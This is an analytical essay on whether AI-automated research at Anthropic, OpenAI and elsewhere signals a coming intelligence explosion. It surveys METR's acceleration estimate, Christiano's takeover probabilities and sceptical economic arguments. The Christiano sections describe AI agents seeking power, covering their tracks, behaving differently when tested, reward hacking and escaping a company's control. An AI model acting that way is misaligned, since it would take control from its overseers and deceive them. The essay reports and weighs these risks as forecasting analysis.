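Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. A footnote in the policy distinguishes doubled progress from doubled productivity. Researchers at a company that met this test would therefore be working several times as fast, so Kwa objected that the threshold comes late. Kwa estimated that AI would have to be doing over 90 percent of the coding before Anthropic reached it.

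Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the report, says the company sounded less sure of this than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

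According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR had read, gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration shown by one leading indicator, which came to 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

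METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said they might have crossed the early-warning threshold by then. METR seems right about the wording. Both statements were defensible, but a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further off than Anthropic's own staff did. The threshold also covers progress that Anthropic only expects, so an estimate just under 2 while progress was accelerating left very little room.

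Anthropic's position changed quickly in November. It first told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

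Anthropic did not say that it had observed a doubling caused by AI, and it had legitimate reasons not to. Its policy compares present progress with the fastest sustained past rate, while METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which METR said may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would give a smaller ratio. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

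### What forecasters had expected

Almost nobody who published a forecast had expected this much speed-up so soon. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Project's new model, which put automated coding three to five years later than before. This was in significant part because the project now expected smaller speed-ups before full automation, a change in the wrong direction if METR is right.

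Older forecasts look even slower. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study of forecasters, started from the view that AI might match people on months-long research projects in under a decade. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected AI to speed up research engineering at leading companies about twofold by early 2027. That forecast covers labour uplift in only one part of the work, and Kwa's estimate for researchers as a whole was already higher by mid-2026.

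Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research rose through the year. In April, the company said the speedup was "well short of" a doubling. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of at least 1.5x from the report that came with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment, and about 1.7x from a later report.

Outsiders had good reason to distrust the higher estimates. In spring, Anthropic's staff said that Mythos made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted this, but accepted that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. By Cotra's arithmetic, a doubled pace in October implies a productivity gain of at least fourfold. Anyone who made that argument in spring and now believes METR should therefore expect powerful AI sooner than they did then.

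How far forward is less clear, because METR studied only Anthropic. Its calculation with all developers' models gave a much smaller acceleration, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Cotra wants to know whether the acceleration compounds. If it does, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A single change of slope, measured over twelve months, can't show whether it compounds. That would take a second change, with the index rising noticeably faster than 29 points a year.

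## Christiano's 2026 scenario of superintelligence within a year

METR's finding also influenced Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay had made the standard case for a slow takeoff. He now thinks there is a reasonable chance that within a year companies will produce AI much better than people at almost everything. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. Two months later he gave three public lectures in Toronto, hosted by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and on 16 November Patel released a long interview with him.

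Christiano told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, thinks Christiano's seat on the board undermines his warnings. Christiano had already explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) why he took the seat. He didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he hoped to help OpenAI do better.

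### The estimates and their conditions

Christiano gave several numbers that autumn, for different events under different conditions. He uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, as people do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes this definition from the first lecture, along with the "coin flip" below. The 20 percent figure comes from Wilkins.

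| Date in 2026 | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Loss of control within a year | All things considered | 4% |
| 9 September | Loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| 9 November | Takeover within three years | Development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November lectures | AI with the wrong goals ends normal life within a year | None stated | "Maybe 20 percent" |
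| 16 November | Superintelligence within a year | Development does not slow | About 1 in 3 |
| 16 November | Takeover within a year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| 16 November | Takeover within a year | Developers go at full speed | "Significantly more than" 10% |

Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence applies if nobody slows down, while his 10 percent risk of takeover seems to allow for companies or governments slowing down. At full speed, he puts the risk of takeover well above 10 percent. If only a superintelligence could take over, he must think that one built within the year would have well over a 30 percent chance of doing so (10/33). The 20 percent includes collateral damage as well as takeover.

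Christiano raised his estimate for the coming year from 4 percent to nearer 10 in about two months. According to Constantin, he pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Both are mainly evidence about work that somebody can check, because a computer can verify a proof and METR was most confident about tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. They are better evidence of how soon AI could automate research than of what it could then do elsewhere. Christiano had warned in September that his numbers were subjective beliefs and didn't come from a model that gives stable estimates.

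### The months after full automation

The scenario starts when AI takes over all of AI R&D. Christiano wrote in September that OpenAI had predicted it might have AI capable of this within 18 months. He thought reaching that point could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. After the takeover, better algorithms and training increase both the number of AI researchers a company can run and the quality of each one. This is the feedback loop whose strength *r* measures. He called the evidence about the loop's strength very uncertain, but thought it might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and the shortage of chips.

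If it is, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the whole period since the transformer was developed in 2017. That would be nine years of progress in half a year, or 18 times the average pace. If algorithms have become twice as efficient about once a year since then, nine years of progress is nine doublings, and each would now take 20 days on average. Christiano believes this would result in superintelligence.

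Christiano's six-month timeline is much faster than Greenblatt's estimate, in which automated research would bring four to five years of progress in one year. A company would also have time for only two training runs in succession, because a leading model takes about three months to train. Each new model would have to represent more than four years of progress. Companies might shorten the runs or keep improving models they had already trained. Even so, Davidson's model of retraining suggests that an explosion would usually take longer than six months.

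For superintelligence to exist by November 2027, AI would have to take over the research by about May 2027 if the explosion lasts six months, or by about January if it lasts ten. Nearly all the AI Futures Project's estimates for a superhuman AI researcher are later than that. These estimates are compatible with Christiano's, since he gives superintelligence within a year only a one-in-three chance even at full speed. For it to happen, several things would have to go quickly at once.

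People would stop doing the research before they lost control of the AI systems it produced. Christiano thinks that loss of control is quite likely at some point during a rapid explosion. He told Patel that building better graders and fixing reward hacks, which are tricks that earn an AI credit without doing the task properly, should help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no current approach alone had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find a solution during the explosion, when people will have the least time to check it.

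### From the data centre to the world

Training AI largely inside data centres is fast, but much of what people do happens outside them. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes the "sim-to-real gap", a robotics term for the difference between performance in simulation and in reality. The robotics company Figure trained a model to walk in simulation, and the same model could then walk in a real robot without changes. The method works less well for many other tasks. Lee thinks the gap helps explain why AI is transforming programming and mathematics but not law or sales, and doesn't expect massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

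Christiano argued to Patel that superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. He also thought that people could have very little chance of competing with or controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. On this view, a system could start out without some practical skills if it were so good at learning that it could pick them up quickly, much as an experienced engineer learns a new machine faster than a beginner.

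AI would have some advantages in doing this. If a million copies each spent one day at work and shared what they learned, they would gain about 2,700 years of experience. But some lessons take time however many copies there are, such as whether a drug causes harm after five years. The argument is therefore most convincing for work with quick feedback, such as programming or negotiation. It is also more convincing for loss of control than for Christiano's broader forecast of AI that is better at almost everything, since an AI could escape human control while still being bad at some jobs, such as nursing.

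ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, models a related difficulty. AI researchers might make changes that raise a measurable score but do little to make a model more useful in practice. The model adapts the AI Futures Project's November forecast by letting AI improve more slowly at judging which scores to trust. If this judgement improves as fast as other research taste, AI better than top experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast, the date is February 2029.

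The one-sixth figure is an assumption, and the model has the same weaknesses as the model it adapts. But it shows how a lag in a single hard-to-train ability could delay superintelligence well beyond Christiano's year, though by less than two years. The delay would be much longer if AI had to learn most jobs slowly by doing them.

### How people might lose control

Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. Christiano worries that this could motivate the agents to seek power and resources, undermine human control and cover their tracks. In September he wrote that recent incidents showed that this was more than a theoretical possibility. An intelligence explosion would make the problem harder to solve and quickly raise the stakes.

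Tests might not reveal the problem in time. Christiano warns that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A sufficiently capable system could also recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

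In the blog post *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026), whom the interview persuaded, summarises the scenario as AI agents gaining effective control of the company they operate in and then spreading outside it. Christiano used to describe a much slower loss of control, in which people gradually stop understanding what their AI subordinates are doing. In 2018 he also thought rivals would limit the power of whoever was ahead. He now fears that if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its systems or methods and race ahead, so he wants companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect that work.

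### What remains of the 2018 view

Christiano told Patel that he was "generally very happy" with many of his past predictions about AI. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the scenario is remarkably close to one Christiano might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing. Whether the scenario contradicts the 2018 essay depends on which of the essay's claims one considers.

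Christiano's prediction that weaker AI would come first has held up, since AI was speeding up research at Anthropic before it could do that research alone. He now says there is "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth, as part of an argument that people will probably have to slow the transition down. He meant that there would be upheaval, not a jump above the trend. Progress could be continuous and still be far too fast for anyone to manage. Nobody can yet test whether the last steps to full automation will be as gradual as the earlier ones.

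The claim about economic growth is harder to reconcile with this scenario. The 2018 argument required weaker AI to transform the world, not just to exist. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, weaker AI will have hardly any time to do that. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year, so it would have to grow by 83 percent in the final year to double over the four years ending in November 2027. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that progress had doubled, which is a puzzle for anyone who expects economic effects to come early.

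A takeoff could still meet Christiano's formal definition of slow after superintelligence arrived. If building factories and robots took time, output might grow by 10, 20, 30 and then 40 percent in successive years, a 2.4-fold increase over four years without a doubling in any single year. Christiano would still have been wrong that AGI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

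Economic growth might not accelerate much. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, at which output takes 14 to 18 years to double. If they are right and superintelligence arrives in 2027, it will come before rapid growth, as Yudkowsky expected. If AI can learn most jobs only by working throughout the economy, superintelligence would come later and Christiano's original order would be more likely.

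Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff, and in 2021 he gave it about a one-in-three chance. His growth forecast also hasn't failed yet, because he didn't expect rapid growth this early.

His dates have changed most. In 2021 he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that within ten years AI would double what people get done. In 2023 he gave a 15 percent chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence by late 2027 is a very large change, even though the three forecasts are for different events.

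He also expected one to five years to pass between doubled human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. Counting from when researchers at Anthropic became twice as productive, probably by mid-2026, superintelligence in late 2027 would fall near the short end of that range. But Christiano meant people in general, and productivity hasn't yet doubled in most of the economy. In his new scenario, AI research might therefore complete the transition before other work had properly begun it.

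### Whether forecasters are overreacting

Others changed their forecasts on much the same evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and finds 2027 plausible, because he thinks automated research will compress a great deal of progress into one year.

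Mowshowitz thinks these changes are in the right direction but worries that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He objects to treating superintelligence that year as the baseline scenario rather than a possibility. This criticism fits Christiano less well than it fits the AI Futures Project, which thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

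Mowshowitz argues that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the forecast dates a lot. He also thinks much of the November revision was overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so METR's report should have surprised people less than it did.

Christiano says that losing control of the future during 2027 is unlikely but a realistic possibility, and that any plan should also work if superintelligence takes longer. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slows down and AI still isn't close to automating AI research by the end of 2028.

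## The case that automated research will not cause a takeoff

Many people who follow AI closely expect it to keep making researchers faster without causing any abrupt change. Some doubt that people will leave the loop any time soon. Others think that even if people left it entirely, progress wouldn't accelerate out of control, because each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Most still think AI is useful. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, accepts that self-improvement is real and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but doesn't think this will lead to a fast takeoff.

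### From delegating a task to an explosion

A chart of how far Anthropic had automated its work set off speculation about superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, wrote in September 2026 that people were confusing six things: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating the whole research process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

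Each of these stages can happen without the next. A researcher who gives AI an experiment to run and then rewrites half the code has delegated the task without automating it. A company might automate every task on its list and still need people to decide what goes on the list. Progress could also speed up once, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, and then continue at the new pace without accelerating further.

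Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. A year earlier, many people had hoped or feared that output would explode and engineers would become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is unclear whether users are better off, and some teams have had trouble with poor code, maintenance and burnout. Narayanan thinks AI research should follow the same pattern unless there is good evidence that it won't.

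He adds that science as a whole can slow down while each scientist gets more done. By most measures this was already happening before AI, and AI may make it worse, because people who consult the same few models end up with similar ideas. A company can pursue productivity instead of real progress for years without noticing, because productivity is easy to see while progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

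Even if AI did every task, Narayanan expects people to remain essential for what he calls "interstitial" work, the work between tasks. In his view, AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify, but interstitial work is hard to formalise and research can't do without it. His team's tests found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but his argument doesn't rely on this because AI might soon overcome those weaknesses.

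AI already does many things nobody can specify, which counts against this argument. Programmers never managed to write down the rules for recognising a face, but neural networks learned to do it from examples. They might learn interstitial work the same way, especially since much of it happens in writing. But training also requires some way to tell good examples from bad ones, and it may take a year to judge whether a team dropped the right project.

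METR's November estimate weakens the comparison with software engineering. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so its result is direct evidence about whether progress is faster, regardless of how the company divides its tasks. Narayanan could answer that benchmark scores are the kind of measure people mistakenly optimise. METR was also less sure about broader, vaguer work.

Narayanan doesn't rule out full automation. He thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and that they could lose control if AI research became a closed loop. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference that July, he said that AI would spread like earlier technologies "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, perhaps from recursive self-improvement, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone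 out of work. This view is easier to defend than the claim that research itself can't accelerate uncontrollably, because most of the obstacles he has in mind lie outside the laboratory.

### The slowest task sets the pace

Economists have a more general argument for the same conclusion. Charles Jones, at Stanford, has written about "weak links", tasks that are essential to production and hard to improve. A factory with excellent machines but an unreliable power supply gains little from better machines. The argument extends Amdahl's law to slow tasks that are also improving. Once AI has made the other tasks nearly free, the slow ones determine how fast output can grow.

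Suppose that research needs two kinds of work in equal measure. AI makes the first ten times more productive every year, while the second improves by 5 percent a year. If *a* and *b* are their productivities and one is a fairly poor substitute for the other (a σ of one half), then

output = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

| Year | Fast task | Slow task | Output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
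| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.90 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.10 | 2.18 | 15% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 6% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.22 | 2.43 | 5% |

Output nearly doubles in the first year, which might look like the start of a takeoff, but by the fourth year it is growing no faster than the slow task, even though the fast task is still improving tenfold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It also announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

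OpenAI released more detailed figures in November, in a second *Research acceleration* report subtitled "The jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the main results. Agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. So agents are weak at some difficult engineering as well as at taste and strategy.

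The usual reply is that a task is a weak link only while AI can't do it. AI tends to improve quickly at work that is easy to measure, such as writing inference code, where anyone can check whether the code works and how fast it runs. If the failure rate is still near 75 percent in a year, the weak-links argument will look much stronger. A permanent weak link would have to be something AI cannot learn or speed up, such as waiting for a factory to be built.

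Jones's argument is also a better reason to expect an eventual limit on growth than to expect little growth before that limit. If only 1 percent of the work stayed slow, research could still speed up about 100-fold, enough for a takeoff. The argument is therefore more convincing about the whole economy, which includes a lot of slow physical work, than about AI research, where the slow part might be small.

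### What more AI has bought so far

Futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that even if AI did all the research, an explosion wouldn't follow, because the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, and says he could easily be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

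*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, an October follow-up by Naam (2026), reports that OpenAI's use of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) rose 124-fold per researcher, while each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. A 124-fold rise is almost seven doublings, so each doubling of AI activity came with about 7 percent more experiments. The agents' contribution may be even smaller than that. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's computing power also grew, so nobody can say how much of the increase in experiments came from the agents.

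Tokens are a poor measure of labour, however. An agent may use a million tokens reading files a person would have ignored, and researchers waste more when tokens are cheap. The number of experiments also doesn't measure their quality. A researcher who used AI to choose better experiments might learn much more without running more of them. Naam's figures show that research does not speed up in proportion to AI activity, but few people who expect an explosion believe it does.

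He also argues that progress keeps getting more expensive, because more training and more thinking time bring steadily smaller gains. Anthropic has reported that stronger AI was key to keeping up its current pace. If so, AI's help might mostly offset the growing difficulty of research. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent costs, or nearly $6 million over a 250-day working year.

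The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues more generally that predictions of runaway growth rest on assumptions with too little support. One of his reasons is that easy ideas run out. For example, computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but by one leading estimate the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18.

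That example is weaker evidence against a takeoff than it seems. If chips doubled in density every two years, they doubled about 21 times in that period. Research productivity fell 18-fold, so research effort had to grow 18-fold, or about four doublings, to keep the pace steady. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings in chip density, close to the figure in Davidson's 2023 model and far above the *r* of 1 that an explosion needs. So a runaway loop is possible even if ideas get much harder to find, provided that better technology supplies the extra researchers, as AI might but chips never did.

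Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is a more serious challenge. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement *s* times as large. The loop runs away only if *s* reaches 1. Below that, the total improvement is 1 + *s* + *s*² + …, or 1/(1 − *s*), times the original. If *s* is 0.2, one fifth of the strength needed, the feedback adds 25 percent to the original improvement. At a tenth, it adds 11 percent.

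But the data behind this estimate come from a period when people still did much of the research, and the feedback should strengthen sharply as AI replaces them. Naam correctly answers that removing people doesn't remove diminishing returns, but the estimates of *r* from past research already include diminishing returns, and for language models they were above 1 before any adjustment for scarce chips. His calibration is good evidence that the assisted stage won't produce runaway progress by itself, but much weaker evidence about the automated stage.

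METR's findings have also made one of Naam's arguments out of date. He wrote in September that there was no sign of acceleration. His estimate may still hold, because a single speed-up doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Two METR researchers who worked with seven economists on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* were more cautious than either side. In a July note published by METR (2026), they wrote that an acceleration might fizzle out for lack of data, experiments or computing power for training and running models, or because AI might get better at research without getting better at other things. They didn't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

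### A million copies

The case for a short automated stage relies heavily on a company's chips being able to run millions of AI researchers at once. In his October essay, Naam disputes how much those researchers would achieve. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents speeds up problem-solving but helps much less with solving harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether.

Suppose that going from one agent to ten raises the difficulty of the problems they can solve by some amount, and that each further tenfold increase adds half as much as the one before. A billion agents would then bring less than twice the gain of the first ten. If each tenfold increase added the same amount, a billion would bring nine times the gain. Models that predict an explosion usually assume something much closer to equal gains from each tenfold increase.

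OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, is a difficult case for Naam's argument, because many people credit it to a swarm of 10,000 agents. But nobody has published what 100 agents would have done with the same model. If they would have needed only a few more weeks, the swarm mostly made the work faster, as Naam says. His argument also concerns copies of today's models, whereas an explosion would produce better models as well as more copies. Speed could still matter a good deal if each faster generation is also a little smarter.

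### Judging what is worth improving

AI learns fastest where somebody can score its work, and research decisions are often hard to score. The model by ronbodkin, which delays superintelligence by letting AI improve slowly at knowing which scores to trust, divides research into three steps. AI tries ideas in small experiments, runs the best one at full scale, and ends up with a model that is more useful or isn't. In effect,

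real gain = gain in the small experiment × transfer × validity.

Transfer is the share of a small experiment's gain that remains at full scale, and validity is how well the measured gain carries over to real use. If the experiment shows a 10 percent gain, transfer is 0.8 and validity is 0.5, the real gain is 4 percent. If an AI found five times as many such improvements but had learned to exploit the tests, lowering validity to 0.1, it would achieve no more in total.

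Companies can train AI to predict transfer because they soon find out whether an idea worked at scale. Validity takes much longer to check. In the main version of the model, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's judgment of transfer by three standard deviations, but its judgment of validity by only half a standard deviation. It would take eight months of such progress for AI's judgment of transfer to rise two standard deviations, from the level of a typical researcher to that of roughly the best one in forty. The same improvement in its judgment of validity would take four years.

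Even so, slow improvement in judging validity delays TED-AI by only 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, because other parts of the research speed up and make up for much of the weakness. The objection is therefore a better argument for a later takeoff than for no takeoff.

Reed (2026) makes a stronger version of the argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*: no amount of automated research inside a company would produce general superintelligence, because most of the data needed outside coding will exist only after AI has worked throughout the economy. If Reed is right, progress would have to wait for hospitals, law firms and factories to adopt AI, which would probably take years.

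### Patel's replies

Dwarkesh Patel used to make some of these arguments, then wrote an essay explaining why he changed his mind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered readers of that essay. One of them used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He said that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor.

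He thinks this matters less than it seems, because AI only has to get good at AI research. GPT-6 is also uneven, yet it does nearly everything better than GPT-3. If automated research makes that much progress in a year, the resulting model should again be better at nearly everything, including the work AI does badly now. This is a good reply to people who judge how likely a takeoff is by how well AI does their own job. However, it assumes that the next stretch of progress will be as broad as the last one, when companies were also adding huge amounts of human data and computing power.

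Another reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is defining the measure. Turning a vague goal into something AI can pursue without cheating takes data and practice environments, and she thought Patel had assumed that AI would supply them. Patel replied that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether it could work out general relativity if trained only on text from before 1700.

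Patel also argues that improvements found on narrow tests tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and these models now help with many other tasks.

On data, he cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, using perhaps $100,000 of computing. They compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other field, and AI that replaced them could do it too.

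This answers Wu well for pre-training but is less convincing for the later stages, in which companies train models on scored tasks that experts often have to write. It also relies on text prediction as the measure, which Yudkowsky in 2021 considered a poor guide to usefulness. Patel's other tests are harder to game, but a model that passed them might still be a poor judge of which product or treatment would help people.

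Naam makes a similar point with numbers in a November essay on internal data. If METR's benchmark results are extended using scores on the Epoch index, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by 1 September would take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

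The 80 percent figure, which is in minutes, seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that agents finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks alone. Both can be true if the chance of success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Agents at work may fail because they lack context or because the request made no sense, and this can happen on short tasks too. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible as stated, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. The 80 percent figure therefore understates how much agents can do, but it is a fair guide to how often somebody has to check on them.

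### What Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has perhaps the most carefully quantified sceptical view. He discussed it with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from 27 November. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, though during the conversation he said 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave people working alongside AI for more than a decade.

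Erdil and Kokotajlo agree about much of what AI will do soon. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. They disagree about how likely a software explosion is. Erdil doubts that AI could learn to use a fixed stock of chips and human data efficiently enough to keep the loop going through many factors of ten, and he thinks the evidence is too thin to justify a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do would then "melt away".

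The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo is smaller than it sounds. Suppose one person gives a 50 percent chance that companies automate AI research in time and a 35 percent chance that an explosion follows. The product is 17.5 percent, within Erdil's range. Someone who says 80 and 70 percent gets 56 percent, which is close to Kokotajlo's estimate. All four inputs are defensible, because so little is known about *r* and about how far labour can replace chips. Patel concluded that the two agreed on more than he had expected, including that a 20 percent chance is enough to require a serious plan.

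### Why revenue slowed while progress sped up

Patel asked Christiano why OpenAI's revenue growth slowed in the autumn of 2026 if AI is improving twice as fast, since one might expect customers to spend more on it. Sceptics answer that the measured gains are in tasks with clear instructions and answers, while most of what customers need is messier, so a higher score doesn't make the product much more valuable.

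Other explanations fit a takeoff just as well. METR measured Anthropic's progress, and OpenAI could lose customers to Anthropic even while the industry was growing. METR also counted unreleased models, which bring in no revenue. And if a company halves its price and customers use twice as much, its revenue stays the same although its AI is doing twice the work.

OpenAI may also be deliberately giving up revenue. Noah Smith's introduction to Naam's September essay includes a report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company's top priority by a wide margin was AI that can do AI research, ahead of models that sell. Chips that run experiments can't serve customers at the same time. A company that believed an explosion was close would make that choice whether or not its belief was correct.

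A few months of revenue at one company can't show which of these explanations is right. Total spending on AI, adjusted for falling prices, and sales of the strongest internal models, once customers can buy them, would be more useful. If those models score far higher and customers still pay little more for them, that will support Naam and Narayanan. A slowdown at OpenAI alone is stronger evidence against Christiano's old expectation, that weak AI would transform the economy first, than against a takeoff that begins inside the laboratories.

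## A century of technology in a decade: what could follow automated research

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case that a takeoff beginning in laboratories would spread quickly to the rest of the world. They argue that once AI can replace human researchers in most fields, a hundred years of technological progress would probably take less than ten.

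### From more AI researchers to faster progress

The world's human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of AI research effort by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers can grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the human rate, which is the basis for their claim that AI research effort grows more than 500 times as fast as human effort.

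That ratio makes the gap sound larger than it is. AI effort doubles every 11 weeks or so and human effort every 18 years, so in doublings AI is about 80 times as fast. The ratio also compares only growth rates, and AI's growth hardly matters until AI does a large share of the research. Suppose it starts at 1 percent of human effort:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Total compared with the year before |
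|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 | 21 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match total human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year, because training runs have stopped getting bigger and there is no runaway acceleration in software progress. Over ten years, AI research effort would still grow by a factor of about 10 million.

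To work out how much effort a century of progress needs, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α*S*^λ*A*^(−β).

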